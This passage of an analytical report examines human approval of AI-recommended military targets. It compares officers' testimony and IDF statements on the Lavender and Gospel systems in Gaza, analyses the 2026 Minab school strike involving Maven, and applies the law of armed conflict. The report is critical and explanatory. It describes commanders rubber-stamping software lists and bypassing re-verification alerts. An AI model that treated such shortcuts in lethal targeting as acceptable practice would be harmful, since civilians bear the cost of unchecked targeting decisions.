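A force only has to show that its analysts make fewer errors with the software than without it, even if its approvers are still prone to automation bias. It should also test the software alone, because Lushenko cites research in which human-machine teams did worse than the better of the two would have done separately. If the software made fewer identification errors alone than with an approver, the approver would be making target lists less accurate. The force might still want a human to weigh proportionality, but it could no longer defend human approval as a check on identity.

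## Testimony and official accounts from Gaza

The most detailed public account of officers approving AI-proposed targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza. The war began after Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023 that killed around 1,200 people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) call its central claims false.

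### The officers' account

The officers described three tools. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) marks buildings that militants supposedly use. Lavender marks people. It analyzes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, looks for features that known militants share, and scores almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Where's Daddy tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts officers when one of them enters their family home.

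Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior members of Hamas. B., a senior officer, said this was the peak, because the number depended on the score required to mark someone. On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and superiors shouted at the staff for more targets. When the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, the software began to propose police officers and civil defense workers as targets.

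According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand and found the software right in 90 percent of cases. From then on, officers didn't have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to make sure the target was male. The army knew of no female operatives, so a woman on the list meant the software had made a mistake. *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, an Arab News article that relays the Guardian's version of the interviews, quotes a source who claimed to have "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

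Two sources said that the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, where it had previously allowed none. They said that on several occasions it authorized killing more than 100 civilians to target a battalion or brigade commander. The officers also said that the army usually struck people at home at night, because they were easiest to find there, and preferred unguided bombs for junior operatives, because guided ones were expensive and scarce.

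Some of the six defended the system. B. trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer thought verifying a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person.

At the reported 10 percent error rate, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 people who weren't militants. The unclear definition of an error is a bigger problem with the 10 percent estimate than chance, since a sample of 300 would put the true figure within about three percentage points. In one passage Abraham describes the sample as testing "affiliation with Hamas", and in another he treats the errors as people outside its military wing. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so many civilians had some affiliation with it. One source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defense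 workers. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a rescue worker as a correct result. They also tested only one threshold, and the error rate would normally rise when officers lowered it.

### The military's account

The IDF (2024) published a description of the tools in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. In this account, a trained analyst identifies each target, an authorized intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The Gospel suggests buildings for an analyst to study. Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that cross-references existing intelligence about militants, and an analyst may not rely solely on someone's presence in it.

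In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science and AI center in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. In footage that Abraham obtained, the officer described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The officer said Israel first used the system in 2021, and stressed that people make the final decisions. The officer may have been describing a system other than Lavender, but the IDF denied using any system of this kind.

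The military's description of the Gospel has also changed. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the IDF said it was using AI to select many targets in real time. The IDF now says its tools don't select targets. The earlier wording may have been imprecise publicity, but it was closer to what the officers later described.

### Points in dispute

Abraham's sources and the IDF agree on several points. Both say that the Gospel and Lavender help the army find targets in large amounts of intelligence, and that the army estimates civilian harm before a strike. Both treat any member of Hamas's military wing as a potential target, whatever the person's rank. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* quotes one of Abraham's own sources describing bombing as "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The IDF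 doesn't deny using unguided bombs, though it says that the clear majority of its munitions are guided.

They contradict each other on these questions:

| Question | The officers | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores people by how likely they are to be militants | Cross-references existing intelligence |
| Did it produce a list of people to attack? | Yes, with up to 37,000 names | No |
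| What did analysts have to check? | Little beyond the target's sex, after the first two weeks | Whether each target met the legal definition, by independent examination |
| Who authorized strikes? | One intelligence officer reports authorizing hundreds of strikes on homes | Operational commanders, and never the officers who identified the targets |
| How did the army limit civilian deaths? | By a number for each rank of target | By assessing each strike individually |
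| Did it prefer to strike people at home? | Yes, as a first option | It rejects the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes" |

Some of these accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The army could have had a ceiling of 20 deaths and still required a commander to assess each strike below it. The IDF denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, but it could truthfully deny that and still have preferred to attack junior militants at home. The IDF also says that its legal policy on who is a lawful target didn't change during the war, while the officers describe a change in practice, from bombing only senior commanders in their homes to bombing members of any rank. Both statements could be true if junior members had always been lawful targets and the army had previously chosen not to bomb them in their homes.

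In its two statements, the IDF gives no error rate, no threshold and no figure for the time an analyst spends on a target. It doesn't mention Where's Daddy.

### Three decisions within one approval

The statement that a human approved a strike in Gaza could refer to any of three decisions, and the two accounts assign those decisions to different people.

In the officers' account, the army had made most of the decision to accept a person as a target before anyone saw a name. It had designated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target for assassination, adopted Lavender's lists, and let staff change the threshold for inclusion. An officer with 20 seconds to review a name could remove a woman but had little basis for removing a man. In the IDF's account, the analyst and the authorized intelligence officer decide on each target individually.

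The officers say the army set the number of civilian deaths it would tolerate by the target's rank, so whoever approved a strike on a junior militant started from an allowance of 15 or 20. Abraham doesn't identify who chose the numbers. The IDF says the operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike against its military advantage.

**Timing the strike.** B. said that staff entered the marked people into automated systems, and that as soon as one of them was at home, "he immediately became a target". A human had chosen the rule, the software flagged anyone who met it, and the air force carried out the attack. Abraham's sources said that on several occasions the bomb hit the house when the target wasn't there, because officers hadn't verified the information in real time. The IDF says only that its procedures set out the steps between approval and attack, including feasible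 precautions.

The timing decision also carries a risk that older procedures mostly avoided. Wolf explains that soldiers who meet a possible fighter usually have to answer only one question, either whether the person is a member of the group or whether the person is the named individual they are looking for. Using a system like the one the officers describe requires answering both.

A commander could have weighed the civilian harm carefully and still taken the target's identity from a list that nobody had checked. The officers' account of 20 seconds and the IDF's account of individual assessments would then both be partly accurate, because they would describe different decisions.

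### The law applied to the officers' account

The army measured how often the software was wrong, a precaution Wolf considers basic. If the 90 percent figure is right, it exceeds the 80 percent that Vestner uses as an example of a threshold for doubt. So the error rate alone doesn't prove a breach. The stronger argument is that Article 57 required the army to take every other feasible precaution, and the officers describe it taking almost none.

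The check that the target was male could catch only a few kinds of error. According to the sources, Lavender wrongly marked militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. The check would catch the mistake if a militant had given his old phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his brother. If one in ten of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women, the check would reduce the share of errors on the list from 10 percent to 9.1 percent.

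Better checks were probably feasible. *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, puts the staff of the IDF's targeting directorate in the hundreds. Two hundred analysts could divide up 37,000 people and spend ten minutes on each in about 31 hours of work per analyst. Ten minutes is too short for a full investigation but long enough to look at who had used the phone. Even if the analysts had other urgent work in the weeks after 7 October, as the army would reply, a junior militant asleep at home is rarely about to attack anyone. The officers attribute the hurry mainly to superiors who wanted more targets.

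According to one source, the protocol was that "even if you don't know for sure that the machine ...", it was statistically fine. That reasoning conflicts with the presumption of civilian status, which applies to each person, including someone who only just met a lowered threshold.

The fixed allowances raise a separate problem under proportionality. If an army carries out 100 strikes on men identified as junior militants, each expected to kill 20 bystanders, and 10 of the men are not militants, those 10 strikes would be expected to kill 200 bystanders for no military advantage. To apply proportionality, a commander would have to discount the expected advantage for the chance that the man is a civilian, and again for the chance that he isn't home. An allowance based only on rank includes neither discount. Striking at night, with the family present, is also hard to reconcile with the duty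 to choose the time and method that minimize civilian harm, unless the army had no realistic chance of finding the man elsewhere.

The officer who spent 20 seconds on a name would still be hard to convict. An officer who knew that one flag in ten was wrong could still honestly believe that this particular man was a militant, which is a defense at the International Criminal Court. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, a 10 percent risk of error is much weaker evidence of recklessness than the 46 percent in the earlier example. The state is more likely than the officer to have broken the law, because its policy allowed such a short check.

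### The law applied to the military's account

If analysts work as the IDF describes, the software raises few new legal problems. It directs an analyst to information, the analyst decides whether the person meets the legal definition, and a commander separately decides whether to attack.

An analyst could satisfy the rule that Lavender may not be the sole basis for a decision by adding one weak piece of evidence. The IDF says that its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorized. An analyst who checks a Lavender entry by reading the reports behind it therefore makes a judgment separate from the software's, but still relies on the same data.

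The IDF's account does not establish that every strike was lawful. A commander can weigh harm badly even with perfect intelligence, and the analyst may still be prone to automation bias.

### The lawyers' readings

Lawyers began to disagree about Lavender within weeks of Abraham's article. Much of their disagreement depends on which facts they start from.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict whom Wolf quotes, says that "an analyst could perform the same task manually", though usually more slowly and less thoroughly. This is reassuring if the task is cross-referencing, but less so if it is deciding which of 2.3 million people are militants, because there the speed allowed the army to attack a class of people it hadn't previously tracked. Gal Dahan and Tal Mimran, writing from Israel, argue for judging the tools as part of the wider targeting process, in which the army verifies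 targets as it would without AI. Their argument depends on that verification taking place, and the officers say it mostly stopped.

Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey's post, subtitled *The Cost of Unregulated AI Decision-Support Systems to Civilians*, starts from the speed of these systems. Wolf counts it among work that focuses on the human operator, including the operator's knowledge, biases and time to decide. Bo and Dorsey's concern is strongest if officers had 20 seconds, and weaker if analysts had time for an independent examination. In September 2026, the German site netzpolitik.org published *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview presenting an analysis by Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak that finds that Lavender violates the law of armed conflict.

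In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) examines the conflict between the accounts and tries to reconcile them. Wolf uses the reported facts as an illustration and states that the article doesn't imply the army used the systems as reported.

Wolf's position depends least on whose account is right. If the duty to verify covers the choice of features and the threshold, the army had to take precautions at that stage even if every analyst later did a thorough job. Dahan and Mimran's approach puts more weight on the later stages. This legal disagreement would matter much less if everyone knew what the analysts had done.

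### Reporting and inquiries in 2025 and 2026

Abraham and the filmmaker Rachel Szor returned to the subject in the documentary *NAZA*, which is named after the Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage and premiered in Venice in September 2026. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that the film shows the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The Guardian put the film online on 7 December. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports that it draws on 24 anonymous testimonies. One witness quoted by The National (2026) says that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark", which matches the upper figure from 2024.

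The film's agreement with the earlier accounts adds some support, but the film isn't a fully separate source. Abraham conducted both sets of interviews, and according to Screen Daily's review, The Guardian, +972 or Local Call had already published most of the revelations. Some of the film's 24 witnesses may be the officers he interviewed in 2024.

Defenders of the IDF have challenged the film's interpretation and its witnesses. The Jerusalem Post's article argues that calculating expected civilian deaths isn't evidence of targeting civilians, since the law requires commanders to do it. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how many deaths the army accepted or how good its estimates were. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. An intelligence officer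 might see only the identification of a target and never the commander's later assessment. The objection is weaker against the source who reported personally authorizing hundreds of bombings.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues from the scale of the strikes that a signature on each one reveals very little about who is dying or why. The army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first five weeks of the war, more than double its total for all 51 days of the 2014 war. But the number of strikes doesn't by itself disprove the IDF's account. At about 430 strikes a day, spending 15 minutes assessing each one would take about 107 hours a day, or eleven commanders working ten hours each. A large army could do this, but that doesn't establish that the IDF did.

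A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding that Israel rejects. The finding concerns the war as a whole and doesn't establish how an analyst assessed a particular person named as a target.

### The limits of both kinds of evidence

The officers' testimony is good evidence that some units worked roughly as they describe. Several officers agree on the main points, some describe conduct they could be blamed for, and the lecture footage supports their description of scores and thresholds. Wolf also cites a Washington Post investigation for the check that the target was male. But the testimony is poor evidence of how common these practices were. The figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer, and the limits of 15 or 20 deaths come from two. Readers can't question the witnesses or find out how Abraham chose them, and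 six officers can't establish what happened in every strike room. The total number of deaths in Gaza doesn't show how common the practices were either, because it doesn't separate people killed after Lavender marked them from everyone else.

The IDF's statements summarize its procedure and what the regulations "in force" require, but the IDF offers no records showing that analysts followed them in October 2023. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the available evidence suggests that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but acknowledges that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems. Useful records would be each day's threshold, the results of the accuracy sample with the definition the checkers used, and logs of how long analysts kept each file open.

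The IDF says it examines "exceptional incidents", which would mean comparing an officer's conduct with the army's instructions. If the instructions were to accept the list and check only that the target was male, an officer who did so in 20 seconds would have followed them, and the strike might never count as exceptional.

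## The Iran war and the strike on the Minab school

The United States also relied on a decision-support system in its war against Iran, which it and Israel started on 28 February 2026. On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and by most counts killed more than 150 people. The dispute over Gaza is mainly about how officers classified people, who move around and can join or leave a group. The building in Minab had been a school for about ten years, so a human reviewer should have found that mistake much easier to catch.

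### Maven and the pace of the strikes

The American system was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 and used software to recognize objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the current system as a program for data fusion and decision support. Senior US officials said it helped identify the top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. That would place it in phases 2 and 3 of the American targeting cycle, before the commander's decision.

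The public accuracy figures for Maven are old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from a 2024 report, in which the software correctly identified about 60 percent of objects and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are weak evidence about the system US forces used in 2026, and even weaker evidence about Minab, where the error concerned how a building was used.

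More is known about the pace. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 by the end of the first month. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten commanders had shared the approvals and worked without a break, each would have had a little over 14 minutes per target. The other 12,000 targets work out at about 410 a day, or one every three and a half minutes, which is close to the rate that the Israeli army reported for its first weeks in Gaza. (O'Connor is describing a joint attack, so Israel may have struck some of these targets.)

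These strike rates don't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because armed forces prepare fixed targets such as bases and radar sites long before a war. A force that strikes every 86 seconds may have reviewed its targets carefully or hardly at all. If 20 analysts had worked on the first 1,000 targets for eight hours a day over 60 days, they would have had more than nine hours for each.

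Early preparation creates a different problem, because whether an object can lawfully be attacked depends on what it is at the time of the attack. A file that an analyst checked thoroughly in 2012 may be wrong in 2026, and a longer target list takes more work to recheck. The attackers had more time to recheck targets for the first day than for any later one, because they chose when the war would start.

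Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have mistaken speed and scale for victory. Other former officials said the software largely did what its programmers intended, but the people using it may be unable to keep up.

### How the school became a target

According to Just Security, the school building was once part of a base of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced the building off, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. They painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Public satellite images showed the changes, and the school had had an online presence for years.

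The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies target data to American commands, still labeled the building as part of the base. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking the label against current images or intelligence.

The US military already had some of the correct information. A separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but the findings never got into the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note saying the site was a school. It also describes flaws in the DIA's database and delays in moving to a new one.

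The software that staff used to develop targets displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

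The commanders relied on an old database entry but also overrode an automated warning that the entry might be wrong, so this isn't a simple case of automation bias. They may have seen the same warning on many other targets. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 targets carried it and three of those 600 were wrong. Commanders could easily come to treat the warning as noise, because ignoring it would be right 99.5 percent of the time. If they ignored it every time, though, they would attack all three wrong targets.

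Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the US Navy fires from ships, hit the school between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when 170 to 264 pupils were in the building, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first impact, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed close by. Da Mata and Samimi report in *Schools Under Fire* that the same attack hit 12 structures in the naval compound.

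Just Security asks whether anyone looked at the result of the first impact before the other missiles arrived. If planners had assigned three missiles to the building from the start, nobody may have intended to look. But the duty to cancel an attack continues until the last missile lands, and Navy controllers have long been able to redirect some Tomahawks in flight. Whether they could have done so here depends on the time between impacts and whether anyone was watching the site.

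The Pentagon hasn't published the list that the commander approved. The school may have had its own entry, or it may have been one of 13 buildings in the entry for a naval base. In the second case, a human approved the attack on the base, but perhaps nobody considered whether the school itself was a lawful target.

### The number of dead

The published counts differ widely. The lowest comes from Hengaw, a human rights group that documents abuses in Iran. According to Iran Prism, an anonymous website, Hengaw spent three weeks identifying victims by name and confirmed 58. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) gives a figure of at least 156 civilians in discussing a September 2026 report by a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. Kumar (2026) uses a higher total in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

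| Deaths | People counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, in Cohen |
| At least 175 | Everyone killed | Kumar |
| At least 165 | Pupils, teachers and parents | Just Security |
| At least 156 | Civilians | Opinio Juris |
| 58 | Victims identified by name | Hengaw, in Iran Prism |

Hengaw's figure is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out everyone whose name the group couldn't confirm, and names were difficult to confirm while the Iranian government restricted the internet. The state media figure of 168 dead children would require attendance near the top of the estimated range. It would mean that 64 percent of the pupils died if 264 were present, and nearly all of them if 170 were. Some reports use 168 for the children and others for everyone killed, so journalists may have changed what the number referred to as they repeated it.

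### What part AI played

In the first days after the strike, critics suspected that AI had mistaken the school for a military site. Their suspicion followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and reports that US forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. Investigators have considered human error, an AI-assisted mapping tool and a combination of the two, according to Just Security, and officials have called an AI cause unlikely. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

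Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. His statement was not a finding of the inquiry.

All of these statements could be true. The false label was in a government database before the war, so the error need not have started with Maven. Maven could have read the label, ranked the site highly and proposed a weapon, and a commander could then have approved the strike. An official could call this human error, and a critic an AI system recommending a school.

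Just Security warns that software may have "laundered" the old label by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. An analyst who opens an old file might notice its date, but is less likely to notice it when the same entry appears in a ranked list beside hundreds of recent ones. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that even if AI didn't create the faulty intelligence, it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment.

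AI could also have contributed by increasing the demand for targets, even if Maven made no mistakes. People can attack the wrong building without AI, as they did at the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But if Maven allowed the force to strike 1,000 targets on the first day, and planners working by hand could have managed only, say, 300, those planners might have left a minor building in Minab off the list or had time to recheck it.

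Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups the strike with the attacks on the Kunduz hospital in 2015 and the aid worker's family in Kabul in 2021. The comparison is a good reason to be skeptical of explanations that begin with AI. Software may still have made an old kind of mistake more likely, and the Pentagon could settle that question only by releasing records of what Maven displayed.

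Some targeting experts want more automation. The Decoder describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This check might well have caught the Minab school, which had been online for years. But the commanders reportedly bypassed the automatic alerts about old intelligence. Another alert would help only if someone had to resolve it before the strike could go ahead.

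### Distinction and verification

In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that the law of armed conflict is poorly suited to giving the public the quick legal clarity it wants after an attack that kills civilians. Tests that depend on what a commander knew are especially hard to apply quickly, because the attacking force holds the records. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, therefore sets out the law and proposes specific questions for the Pentagon's investigators.

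Just Security finds a violation of the rule of distinction "on its face", because the target must actually be a military objective and this one was a school. It adds that the United States treats a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is a military objective as sufficient. This disagreement over honest mistakes may not matter much here, because it is doubtful that the belief was reasonable.

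The presumption that a school is civilian applies "in case of doubt", and the Pentagon could argue that its planners had no doubt because the database described a military building. Under the American wording, the old label arguably "indicates" a military objective. The alerts weaken this defense considerably. If users saw alerts that the intelligence was badly out of date and needed checking, they had a reason for doubt.

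The case on verification is stronger. Just Security finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, because the installation was fixed, the data were years old and unclassified images showed that the site had changed. It treats the failure to verify as a separate violation. According to Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the UN mission went further and found a "reckless failure" of verification.

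The Pentagon's best reply is probably that it lacked time. According to The New Arab, analysts were unable to update all the information before the strikes began. But if comparing a target with a recent image takes ten minutes, 50 analysts could check 1,000 targets in less than three and a half hours. Even at an hour per target, they would need only 20 hours. (The staff numbers are invented, and images alone wouldn't settle every case.) The force could also have postponed strikes on targets it had no time to check. Commanders have a fair reason to hurry against a ship or a headquarters, because boats leave port and officers leave buildings once a war begins. That reason is weaker for a building listed only because it stood inside a base.

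The proportionality rule adds little if planners thought the school was a military building with no civilians inside, because they would have expected almost no civilian harm. But if the building had been correctly labeled as a school, planners would have had to count its pupils when estimating civilian harm from the strikes on the base next door, and to consider attacking at night, when the school was empty.

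### War crimes and dereliction of duty

Commentators disagree more sharply about whether anyone committed a crime than about whether the strike was lawful. Just Security concluded that a war crimes case would probably fail, because the Rome Statute punishes "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects" and nobody in the approval chain appeared to have known the building was a school. The American war crimes statute would be no easier to use, because it requires intentional harm and excludes collateral damage.

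Kumar argues that the attack may still be criminal if recklessness led to it, and Amnesty International (2026) says that recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians would have to be investigated as a war crime. The reported warnings support this position, since commanders who override an alert have some notice of the risk. Bo had doubted that lowering the standard to recklessness would catch many people who work with machines, because they often don't notice the risk, but Minab may be an exception.

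Still, a warning that the data are old is much less specific than a warning that this building is a school. A prosecutor would want to know the alert's wording, whether it appeared on this target, and who dismissed it. If a commander dismissed 600 alerts with one instruction, the court would also have to decide whether awareness that some targets were probably wrong amounts to recklessness towards the people in this building.

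The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to treat the school strike as an indiscriminate attack, and therefore as a war crime by the United States. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires for conviction, and the mission noted that it had no replies from the United States and no full account of the Pentagon's inquiry. It also attributed the crime to a state, whereas courts convict individuals of war crimes and would need to establish what a particular person knew.

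"Indiscriminate" is an awkward description of three guided missiles aimed at one building. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I mainly applies the term to attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, or that use weapons that can't be directed at one or whose effects can't be limited. The mission's finding could still be right if attacking a building without checking what it is doesn't count as directing an attack at a military objective. Wolf reasons similarly about classifiers with very high error rates. But on that reading, almost any serious failure to verify a target could count as an indiscriminate attack, which would make the ban on such attacks hard to distinguish from the duty to verify.

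Two legal commentators criticized the mission without defending the campaign. One, writing in Opinio Juris, finds the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing but has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes in the conflict. The other, Rona, thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed at least 22 people. It found that attack disproportionate because the weapon was a missile that scatters fragments over a wide area, so that finding depends less on what the attacker believed about the building.

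Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, which makes a trial there unlikely. Just Security regards dereliction of duty under American military law as the more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to connect the failure to a specific person, and the reported facts suggest several candidates:

- An analyst failed to update the label. The defense would be that the agency gave its analysts more sites than they could review.
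- An officer at Central Command produced the coordinates from the old label. Just Security reads American doctrine as requiring current data, so this officer may have neglected a fairly clear duty.
- A senior commander bypassed the alerts. If the rules allowed commanders to do that whenever speed required it, the commander might have broken no rule, however bad the decision was.

The third case matters most for human approval as a safeguard. The software had paused for a human check, and someone with authority reportedly decided to go ahead without one. Bo's idea of a "forced error" would fit an officer further down the chain of command who then had to work with unchecked data, but it fits the person who decided to skip the check much less well.

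Trumbull warns that focusing on individual accountability should not obscure state responsibility, which doesn't depend on identifying which of these people made the decisive mistake. Just Security's *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), the first of two parts, covers whether the strike broke the law. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) also treat American accountability as a separate topic, in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*.

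### Iran's own duties

The introduction to Boothby's article raises the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military facility. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to move civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible and to avoid placing those objectives in densely populated areas. Iran never ratified the treaty, but customary international law imposes similar duties. Amnesty International told the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military objectives immediately, as far as they could.

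The fence and separate entrances helped distinguish the school from the base but put no distance between the two. Iran had about ten years to move one or the other, and a government that expected war with the United States had good reason to do so. Iran's failure to move either could be a separate breach.

An Iranian violation wouldn't excuse the American strike, because under Article 51(8) one side's violation doesn't release the other from its duties towards civilians. The missiles were aimed at the school building, which would have been wrongly labeled wherever the Iranians had built the fence. The school's location would matter more if the children had died from a blast or fragments meant for the base. The UN mission also found that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people, according to UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight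 of civilians* (2026).

### The Pentagon's inquiry and the leaks

Within a week of the strike, Cohen's sources said, the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment indicated that the United States had hit the school. On 7 March, President Trump nevertheless told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the matter was under investigation. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said a day later that it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

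The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named and who submitted a report to Central Command in April. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. It had published its findings on the Kunduz hospital strike in about seven months.

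As of early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, which it normally does. In that stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. One of Cohen's sources said the Pentagon was in "damage control" and didn't want a repeat of the previous year, when a DIA assessment contradicted the president's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said instead that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, and that it was taking long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military.

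Central Command has let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry learned from its interviews. American forces went on striking Iran for months, and the officers choosing targets could have used a description of how the last mistake happened. Trump said in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but he also said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

Nearly everything the public knows about how the approval chain worked therefore comes from leaks. Outsiders can check some of it: satellite images confirm that the school was separate from the base, and missile fragments and video support the conclusion that the weapon was American. But the account of the bypassed alerts rests on anonymous sources, and outsiders cannot examine the alerts. The sources may also have an interest in who is blamed. Intelligence analysts would be at fault for an outdated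 DIA label and commanders for ignored warnings, so each group has reason to tell reporters about the other's failure.

The leaks also concern only one building out of about 13,000 targets. Journalists investigated it because it was a school full of children. If an old label had led to an attack on an empty warehouse or a closed clinic, few people outside Iran would have heard of it. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 wrong targets in the first month. To estimate the real number, someone with access would have to recheck a random sample of the targets that commanders approved, including those that nobody complained about.

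## State rules and negotiations on human approval

The commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts before the Minab strike may have broken a rule, depending on what their government had written down. Since 2023, states have addressed human control of military AI in many directives, contracts, bills and diplomatic drafts. These texts are good evidence of what a government will accept in public, but they don't reliably show what its forces do. A text adopted by consensus contains only what the least willing state would agree to.

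The texts useful to someone in the colonel's position cover software that only recommends targets and specify what an approver must know, do and record, but few texts do both.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The later edition, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to the weapon's design, so a commander could have a compliant weapon and still use no judgment. A separate clause, as the department summarizes it, requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

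Neither phrase specifies a measure. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has never been clearly defined.

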